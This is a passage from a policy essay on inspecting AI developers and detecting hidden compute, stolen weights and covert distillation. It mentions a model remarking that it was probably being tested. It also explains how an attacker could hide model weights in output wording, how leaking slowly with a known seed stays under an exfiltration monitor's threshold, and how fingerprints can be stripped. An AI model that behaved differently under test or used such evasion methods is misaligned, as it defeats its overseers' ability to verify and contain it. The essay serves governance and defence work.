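AI models can be tested in equally predictable ways. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. Even if a model couldn't detect tests, a dishonest developer could give inspectors a safer version than the one its staff used. An inspector who only sends questions through an interface can't easily tell the difference. One with access to the machines could calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights that staff were running and compare it with the fingerprint of the version submitted for testing. Surprise visits, which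 Charnock and colleagues list as an option, would also help, but the company would have to agree in advance to allow them.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected its nuclear material. Before 1991, inspectors normally visited the sites Iraq had declared and checked that the declared material was still there, and they reported no serious problem.

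After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that earlier inspectors had visited regularly, but in buildings they did not routinely inspect. Even with the new powers, the inspectors relied on outside information, including a defector's account. In June 1991 soldiers refused to let a team enter a site. The team filmed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away, and the soldiers fired warning shots.

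The earlier inspectors had probably been right about the declared material. The mistake was to treat their reports as evidence that Iraq had no other programme. An AI inspector could make the same mistake by checking a developer's declared models and concluding that the developer isn't running any others.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states can accept. It requires them to declare much more, including some research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture and export of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also take swabs, which may reveal tiny particles of uranium long after the work has stopped. To look for gaps, they can compare one country's declared exports with another's declared imports.

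More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. But it binds only states that accept it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

The broader declarations would transfer well to AI. An inspector could compare a developer's chip purchases, electricity use and training logs, much as the IAEA compares exports and imports. The swabs have no good equivalent, because uranium dust is hard to clean up but someone with the right access can delete a log in seconds. Finding undeclared data centres requires other methods.

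### The inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains a stronger power on paper. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state can't refuse, and the convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

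In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, even though some members openly accused others of having chemical weapons. Diplomats and scholars usually give political reasons. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence to justify it. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused can claim to be innocent. The accused might also respond with its own challenge. Members have preferred to ask each other questions privately or use less confrontational investigations.

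The accused state also gets time to prepare. It receives at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, five days in total. Inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime, which makes it harder to remove a tank of nerve agent but would not stop an AI developer from deleting a model or sending a copy abroad.

A domestic authority has fewer diplomatic worries than a foreign government, but some of the same incentives apply. A regulator that raids a famous company and finds nothing will face angry politicians and perhaps a lawsuit. A right to inspect on suspicion may therefore go unused unless the law also provides for routine or random visits, which do not imply that the company is suspected of anything.

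### Common faults and rare crimes

The best argument for inspection is that it doesn't depend on someone inside choosing to report. An inspector who visits several companies can hold them to the same standard and learn what normal records look like, whereas each company knows only its own. The inspector can also compel answers from an executive whom employees are afraid to question.

Suppose an executive secretly uses 600 of a company's 10,000 chips to run an unrestricted model. The cluster provides 240,000 chip-hours a day, but the logs record only 225,600. An inspector who compared the two figures would find 14,400 missing hours and could ask what the chips were doing. A careful executive would disguise the work as ordinary research, and the inspector would then have to check whether the logged projects were genuine.

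That is where sampling becomes a problem. Suppose a company has 100,000 logged projects, and the inspector has time to examine 500 chosen at random. If 5% of the projects break a rule, the inspector is almost certain to find examples. If only five projects are covert misuse, the chance of picking even one is about 2.5%:

1 − (1 − 500/100,000)⁵ ≈ 0.025

The inspector would have to examine about 45,000 projects to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the five. Picking one of them doesn't help if its records look innocent. Inspectors can improve the odds by concentrating on projects that use a lot of compute or have unusual permissions, but someone who knows these criteria can avoid meeting them.

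Permanent staff on site can miss things too. Bank examiners, one of the precedents that Charnock and colleagues cite, work inside the largest American banks. Some were at Wells Fargo while its employees, to meet sales targets, opened what may have been millions of accounts without customers' permission. The examiners' agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, later reviewed its own work and found that in 2010 its staff had learned of 700 whistleblower complaints about employees abusing the bank's incentive schemes, and had failed to follow them up properly. The Los Angeles Times brought the pressure on employees to public attention in 2013.

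Inspectors may also become too friendly with the companies they inspect, especially if those companies pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

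Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose their own verifiers. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that licensed verifiers would compete to improve their methods, and that the government could revoke the licences of those that did poor work. But verifiers might also compete by being easy to satisfy. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could go unnoticed and keep its licence for years. The bill would require Congress's auditors to report annually on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry. The experiment in Gujarat suggests a stronger remedy, in which the government assigns verifiers at random and pays them from fees on developers.

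Finding enough qualified inspectors will be hard. AI companies can pay people with the same skills far more than a regulator can, and an inspector who hopes to work for one of these companies later has a reason to be lenient. A waiting period before changing jobs reduces this temptation, but it also makes the inspector's job less attractive.

### Searches without a warrant

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits how an inspector can enter a business. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one without evidence of a crime by showing that they chose the business under a reasonable general plan, such as a schedule of visits to a dangerous industry.

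Some trades have less protection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers visited a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law that let them inspect businesses that dismantled cars. The owner had neither the required licence nor the required records, and the officers found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search because the trade was "closely regulated". It set three conditions for such inspections:

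- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the trade.
- The regulation needs inspections without warrants to work.
- The law limits the inspections' time, place and scope, so that owners know what to expect and inspectors can't search wherever they like.

The Court took a narrower view in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city rule required hotels to show police their guest records on demand, and a hotel keeper who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court struck the rule down five to four because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before being punished for refusing it. It noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard.

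Frontier AI would be hard to add to that list today, because most American rules for it are less than two years old and mainly require developers to publish and report information. But the Court also observed that hotels pose no clear and significant risk to public welfare, and a government lawyer could argue that a model that helps people make weapons does. If Congress created a system of licences and regular inspections, the argument for treating frontier AI as closely regulated would become stronger over time.

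Lawmakers don't need to win that argument to give inspectors useful powers. For routine requests, a law could let the company go to court before it has to comply. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, because the Attorney General would have to sue to collect a penalty, although daily fines could accumulate while the company argued its case. If the company might destroy evidence, this procedure is too slow, but under *Patel*, officials can ask a judge for a warrant without telling the business. They would have to explain why they wanted to search that company, and would usually need more than a general suspicion of the industry unless the visit was part of a regular inspection plan.

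## What changes when the computing power is hidden?

Training a frontier model in secret means hiding a site that uses as much electricity as a town, which inspectors and witnesses have a fair chance of finding. Running a finished model may take only one machine the size of a large suitcase, which they have very little chance of finding.

### How much there is to hide

A developer would need about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40% of full speed, to perform 10²⁶ operations, the California threshold, in 100 days. At full speed, one H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a number format common in training, so at 40% it would complete about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days.

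Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s use about 70 megawatts alone, and about 150 with the rest of the servers and the network. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use a lower figure per chip, about 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips. The developer's 29,000 chips would therefore need between 29 and 44 megawatts, roughly what 30,000 American homes use on average. If the developer took 200 days, it would need only half as many chips. Nvidia's newer GB200 systems use chips about 2.3 times as fast, so about 13,000 of those would be enough to finish in the original time.

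Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory and uses about 10 kilowatts, about as much as an electric shower. Llama 3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, fits on one such server because it takes up about 405 gigabytes at one byte for each of its 405 billion weights. Even at 5% of full speed, the server could generate about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or some 30 million words a day. A larger model might need several servers, still a tiny fraction of the roughly 3,650 needed for the training run.

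### What outsiders can see of a large site

Cooling equipment is the easiest part of a large data centre to recognise from above. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling towers or large chillers that normally serve much bigger buildings. In a test they cite, software that classifies buildings from satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and they acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit depends on this one analysis. An intelligence agency might be able to recognise smaller sites.

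A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

Infrared satellite images can add evidence that a building is in use. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day because their chips run constantly. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu, which sells such images, claims a resolution of 3.5 metres by day and night. But Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind, so the images would provide a list of places to check.

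Electricity records have a similar limit. A utility can easily see a steady load of 40 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, so the load alone doesn't identify an AI data center. A developer could also generate its own power and avoid the utility.

Purchase records cover more chips but don't always show which building the chips are in. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, partly because it searched only for very large sites. Many of the 4.5 million chips it didn't trace to an owner probably belong to smaller known companies. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million are truly unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest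 hidden cluster.

These methods work less well if the owner tries to hide the chips, for example underground or inside an ordinary factory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

Teague and colleagues examined the possibility of a data centre on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, and a satellite would probably not detect the heat unless the water was shallow and calm. The main problem would be repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 chips, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians can't easily replace a cable inside a sealed underwater capsule.

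Only a rich state could accept such costs, and construction would still be visible. Between 14 and 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cable. Teague and colleagues therefore think a secret project would more likely be on land.

### Training at many small sites

A developer could also avoid having a large site. Ordinary training needs the chips close together because they exchange so much data. With a newer family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then shares a compressed summary of the changes. The sites average these changes and continue. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet with only one exchange every 38 minutes.

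In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) built a simulator to estimate how far a developer could take this approach. The simulated developer has about two years and an internet connection of 100 megabits a second, which many homes have. Each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s. This limit comes from a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. Under the treaty, owners would have to register any larger cluster.

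The simulator multiplies the operations the chips perform by an efficiency factor:

efficiency = loss from infrequent exchanges × loss from compression × loss from averaging

Each of the three terms is the share of the work that is not wasted. Infrequent exchanges waste between 2% and 10% of the work because the copies drift apart. Compression wastes about 1%. Averaging usually wastes the most, between 10% and 85% in most of the simulated runs, because the average of two copies that each found a good solution can be worse than either. Combining the three terms for a run at 34 sites gives an efficiency of 37%.

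Using small sites causes another loss because they can't hold a large model. The developer has to train a smaller model for longer than is sensible, or split a model between sites, which slows training and further reduces accuracy. Rahman therefore also estimates how much compute an ordinary, well-planned training run would need to produce an equally good model.

| Operations performed, after efficiency losses | Sites | Chips | Cost of hardware | Ordinary compute for an equally good model |
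|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the limit in MIRI's treaty | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵, the EU threshold | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵, as for Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | 31,250 of an older type | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶, the California threshold | 4,706 | about 75,000 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

A developer could thus exceed the EU threshold with 34 sites that each use about 20 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite to detect. Exceeding the California threshold is much harder, because it would take about 75,000 chips up to two years, compared with 29,000 chips for 100 days in one place, and the model would be only about as good as one trained normally with a fifth of the compute. Rahman concludes that distributed training can match current frontier models, but the last column suggests this is too strong. However, the simulator may penalise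 small models too heavily, because developers often train small models for longer to get a good model that is cheaper to run.

These estimates also extrapolate a long way. The largest published model trained with these methods, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1/200 as many as the largest run in the table. The simulator's main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. But these methods are improving quickly, and Rahman raised the assumed compression from 16-fold to 150-fold after Covenant-72B appeared.

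### Can anyone catch a distributed run?

Rahman recommends a register of chips that can verify their location, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice, and a limit on memory as well as processing speed. The paper rejects limiting internet speeds because that would affect everyone. It also rejects monitoring traffic, which would achieve little because a site needs less than 40 megabits a second and can disguise its traffic pattern.

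A memory limit would close a gap in MIRI's treaty. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have more than three times the memory, so they can hold a much larger model without exceeding the treaty's speed limit. If owners also had to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, an evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about 50% more.

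An earlier MIRI post by the same researcher, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), argues more confidently that whistleblowers, inspections and a count of existing chips would together make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such a network secret. Part of the argument is that the network would need tens of thousands of sites, and that some technician would surely report it.

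The chance of a report depends heavily on the number of sites. Suppose each site has one technician who knows enough to be suspicious and has a 1% chance of reporting. With 34 sites, the chance that at least one technician reports is 29%. With 170 sites, after the memory limit, it is 82%, and with 4,706 it is practically certain. MIRI's argument is convincing for a run at the California threshold but much weaker at the EU threshold. These figures also assume that the technicians decide independently. A developer could send the same three loyal people to all 34 sites, or tell everyone that the machines are for ordinary research.

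*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a slower timeline, in which large training runs could stop being physically detectable "within a decade" if distributed training continues to scale. The difference depends partly on which runs matter. Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined developer could already hide a run that was at the frontier a few years ago, but a run at today's frontier would still require buying chips in a way that somebody should notice.

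### How many chips have gone missing?

Chip smuggling shows how well large purchases can escape notice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. That would be enough for more than 20 of the 29,000-chip clusters described above, though the chips presumably went to many buyers.

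The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips cited in criminal charges and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in the Chinese grey market by how much each probably sells. The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000.

The wide range mostly reflects how little anyone knows about undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have probably detected about a quarter of all smuggling, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. This is an informed guess, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

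Other estimates are similar. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its estimate of the grey market, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

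Trade statistics are a more independent source. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, although it can't show what the shipments contained. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced diverted chips through six months of government records and says its count almost certainly understates the true number.

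A smuggled chip that the American government can't trace may be used to answer customers' questions in an ordinary Chinese data centre that the local authorities know well. The smuggling figures are good evidence that large numbers of chips can leave the legal supply chain, but they don't measure how many people covertly misuse them.

### Why running a model is easier to hide

Sites that train a model together have to exchange data, but copies of a finished model can work separately. A user with 125 servers could put each one in a different building. The servers wouldn't need to communicate, so they would avoid the losses in Rahman's simulator. Training also takes weeks or months, which gives witnesses time to notice, but someone with a finished model could get the answers they need in an evening and switch the server off.

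*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that legal thresholds such as the EU's count the computation used to train a model but not the computation used to run it. A developer can exploit this by training a smaller model and running it longer on each problem, for instance by generating many answers and choosing the best. In Ansari's example, a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses more computation when it runs.

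Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control how people run models. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. But these tools depend on a cooperative company that runs the model for its customers, and none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings don't cover models on privately owned machines. Anyone who can retrain a model can also remove the safeguards built into it. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second person checked seven and gave five the same rating.

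Even MIRI's treaty, which Rahman calls the most restrictive proposal in the literature, would allow people to own two eight-chip servers without registering them. Its drafters wanted to avoid burdening ordinary users, and a much lower limit would cover many universities and small firms. So a person who ran a stolen model on one such server would not be breaking the rule on registering chips.

Large-scale misuse is easier to detect than one person planning a weapon, because a campaign that needs thousands of agents has to hide a substantial site or rent computing power from someone. If each AI agent generates 50 tokens a second, the server in the earlier example could run about ten agents. The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident would then need 120 servers and more than a megawatt of power. This estimate is rough because OpenAI's models may be much larger than Llama.

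### Where inspection and reporting begin to fail

Inspectors who visit only declared sites will miss an undeclared one of any size, as they did in Iraq. What changes with size is whether satellites, records or a witness can direct them to it:

| Chips in one place | Power | What outsiders can detect | Who might notice something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29,000 | 29 to 44 megawatts | Construction, cooling and grid connection, unless well disguised | Utility, builders, chip sellers, many technicians |
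| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Usually the cooling equipment; concealment may defeat this | Mostly the same people |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Little that differs from a hospital or supermarket | Landlord, chip seller, a few technicians |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Nothing distinctive | Chip seller, perhaps a landlord |
| 8 | 10 kilowatts | Nothing | Whoever sold, installed or uses the server |

The middle columns mostly follow Koopmanschap and Barten, and the last is an inference from what each party normally handles.

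For the two largest sizes, lawmakers could require utilities to report every new connection above 10 megawatts automatically, rather than relying on someone to become suspicious. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres in the world use that much power, few enough that officials could check each new one. A 100-kilowatt threshold would also cover supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses, and the United States alone has millions of commercial customers of roughly that size.

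When the hidden computing power amounts to fewer than about 1,000 chips, a reporting duty depends mainly on the people who sell or handle the hardware. Chip sellers already have some duties to check their customers, but an order for one server is routine, and the buyer can resell the server. A technician may know more but could lose their job for speaking. According to Rahman, the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. The rewards in the act would help if the technician knew that the chips were illegal, but not if the chips were legal and only their use was forbidden.

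A tip is also useful only if an inspector can trust what is at the site. In written testimony to Congress in 2025, Gregory Allen cited an investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which reported that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of its servers. He has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that the alleged methods included using dummy equipment to pass audits. An inspector who makes the chips perform a calculation would be harder to fool than one who reads labels.

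Both designs largely fail inside a hostile state that wants to hide a project. The state can own the utility, choose the landlord and imprison a technician who talks, so a legal duty to report to a foreign authority would be useless there. It can also refuse to let inspectors in. Rahman rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as high against private developers but low against states, and that of short-notice inspections as medium against both. The medium rating seems too high for a state that can delay inspectors at the border.

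Other governments would have to rely on evidence the state doesn't control, such as satellite images and neighbouring countries' trade records. The strongest check is probably at the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and one makes the essential manufacturing machines. If these companies had to account for every chip, a state would find it much harder to build a new hidden cluster. But it could still use the chips it already had, and it would have no reason to declare them.

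## What changes when the model weights are hidden or public?

The developer's logs don't cover private copies of a model, so a duty on developers to report misuse works only for people who use the developer's own service. Who else might notice depends on how the copy came about:

| Situation | Who might still see the misuse |
|---|---|
| The developer runs the model for its customers | The developer, from conversations and accounts |
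| Insiders keep an undeclared copy | Colleagues, the staff who manage the machines, or an inspector who compares their records |
| A thief runs a stolen copy | The thief's associates; a cloud company or landlord sees the machines but not the content |
| Someone runs an open-weight model privately | Friends or associates, if anyone |

Sometimes a few employees hide an undeclared copy of the model weights from their company, or the company hides one from the authority. A developer has a chance to notice stolen weights being transferred out, but an undeclared copy may never leave the building, so monitoring outgoing data won't detect it.

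### Catching weights as they leave

The weights of a leading model probably take up several terabytes, according to Helen Toner, who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she called stealing a file of this size "non-trivial but possible". Earlier that month, hackers had taken four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers.

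A developer can record every access to the weights and require a second person to approve each copy. But the records help only if an insider can't alter them and somebody reads them. Linwei Ding took large amounts of confidential information from Google while working there in 2022 and 2023, and an American jury convicted him in January 2026. According to Toner, state employment laws may discourage companies from vetting and monitoring staff as closely as serious protection would require.

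A developer can also limit the data leaving its servers, but not block it entirely, because customers need answers. An attacker who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in those answers through small choices of wording. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) estimates that an attacker could leak a one-terabyte model this way in about a day from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes daily.

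One defence against hidden messages is to repeat the model's computation on a second, trusted server and compare the results. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A server with the same weights, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same token. An attacker who hides a message has to change some of the picks, and the second server can find those changes. However, tiny rounding differences between machines also change some picks in honest traffic.

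Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimated how likely each mismatch was to be innocent. On one model with 30 billion weights, their method cut the information an attacker could hide to under 0.5%, which would lengthen the one-day theft to more than 200 days. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as under 1 in 100 in one place and as 1 in 10,000 in another.

Even the lower rate would be a problem if every flagged token set off an alarm. Over 250 answers of about 280 tokens each, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about seven false flags, with less than a 0.1% chance of none. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) used the earlier rule this way in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, and it raised false alarms on 98% to 100% of honest streams of that length. The earlier paper hadn't specified how to combine flags over time, so they tested only one way to use its rule.

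Their own method adds up weak evidence across whole answers. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that suspicious mismatches are more common than they should be. After each answer, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is the highest plausible share of honest answers that contain one, and λ sets the size of the bet. Suppose *q* is 10% and λ is 5. The money grows 5.5 times after a suspicious answer and halves after any other. If the traffic is honest, the average result is no gain:

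0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

With fair bets like these, the chance of ever turning $1 into $200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the gambler plays. If an attack makes half the answers suspicious, the gambler's money typically passes $200 after about 11 answers, and the monitor raises the alarm. The real method averages seven such bets, each with a different definition of "suspicious". Allowing for errors in measuring *q*, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

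Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested this on four open-weight models. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor flagged every simulated attack, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It raised no false alarms.

An attacker who knows the seed can imitate innocent mismatches much better, but only by leaking more slowly. The monitor caught every such attack on one model at about 0.026 bits per token, but none on another model at 0.030 within the test's 250 answers. At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens, while leaking a 256-bit password or encryption key would take only about 8,400, or some 30 answers. The method therefore protects the weights much better than it protects a password or key that might unlock them.

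It also protects only one route by which the weights could leave, so it can't detect someone who steals a backup. It depends on the trusted server being honest. The guarantee against false alarms holds only while the prompts, model and equipment resemble those used to measure *q*, so a busy developer would have to recalibrate often.

### Recognising a copy by its answers

If a thief offers a stolen model to the public, its developer can try to identify it by fingerprinting, which means asking the suspect model chosen questions and comparing its answers with the original's. Some methods use patterns already present in the original's answers, and others train the original to give unusual answers to secret questions.

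*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tested SimPrint, a method that reads the meaning of each answer as a 0 or a 1. On three small models, it recovered 96% to 100% of the code, even when the researchers reworded the questions or gave the model different background instructions. If 64 questions each had two equally likely answers, an unrelated model would match at least 61 of them by chance less than once in 400 trillion attempts. Real models tend to give similar answers, so accidental matches would be more common than that.

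A model is much harder to identify when its host is trying to avoid recognition. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten fingerprinting schemes, assuming that the attacker has the weights and knows how each scheme works but doesn't know its secret questions. Their attacks blocked 100% of the fingerprints in eight schemes, 94% in the ninth and 65% in the tenth, and left the models useful to ordinary customers. Broadly, the host can spot the odd questions or alter the answers that would identify the model.

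An innocent company can also look guilty. *iSeal* (2025) points out that anyone can derive a fingerprint from a model's normal behavior, so several parties could falsely claim to own the same model. Comparing the weights directly would be more reliable, but a suspected company has good reason not to give its weights to a rival.

Fingerprinting can already be used to check whether resellers provide the famous models they claim to offer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 models sold by three unofficial services. Eleven failed the identity test, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. The researchers treat a match as supporting evidence, not proof, because the test is probabilistic. An authority could reasonably use a match to decide whom to investigate, but it shouldn't penalise a company on that basis alone.

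A thief who keeps the model on a private machine never has to answer these questions. Investigators who seized the machine could compare its weights directly with the original's, but someone would first have to tell them about the machine.

Some people release stolen copies of models publicly. In 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. It was a company's internal model, which the company had shared privately with early users. The company learned of the leak because anyone could download the model, but by then it was too late to get it back.

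### Copying a model through false accounts

A rival can gain some of a model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. AI companies legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes covert misuse when a competitor barred from the service collects the answers through false accounts.

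Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic noticed repetitive prompts aimed at a few valuable abilities, and accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. It used request metadata to trace some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and when Anthropic launched a new Claude model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

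Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described much larger campaigns. The figures below come from both of Anthropic's disclosures, and for September from press accounts by Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026):

| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
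|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one scheme |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
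| Zhipu, also called Z.AI | June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one scheme |

On its busiest day, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests, about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds on average. A person planning a weapon might need only a few dozen requests. So a company's success against distillation is weak evidence that it would notice a single plotter who splits questions across accounts.

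Detection didn't necessarily end the campaigns either. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic had earlier accused Alibaba of making 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the later one, so the totals can't be added. But most of the 151 million exchanges must have taken place after 5 June or been missed in the first count.

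All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. In April, Toner had judged it unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese developers kept up. The number of exchanges can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't measure how much the resulting models improved.

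Distillation can't copy a whole model, as Toner explained, but it could help a rival build one that nobody monitors and that may lack the original's safeguards. If the rival then releases the weights, anyone can run them privately.

Intermediaries make it harder to tell who the real user is. Anthropic claims that Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' questions to Claude and passed off the answers as its own. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, one question came from a user whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military. The user asked whether a person tracked across hundreds of street cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Anthropic could read the request, but its account records would have led to a fake customer.

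### Sharing warnings between companies

A campaign spread over several AI companies may look small to each of them. Anthropic identified some of the laboratories partly because other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms. The American agencies recommend comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and services that resell access to many models.

Toner told senators that AI companies already share some information about distillation under a 2015 cybersecurity law. But she had heard privately that their lawyers advised them to limit this sharing because of antitrust law, a problem Egan and Heim had feared cloud companies would face. She asked the Justice Department to confirm that companies may cooperate against distillation and other misuse. She also wanted the government to share what its intelligence agencies know about attackers, and companies to share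 the patterns of misuse they detect.

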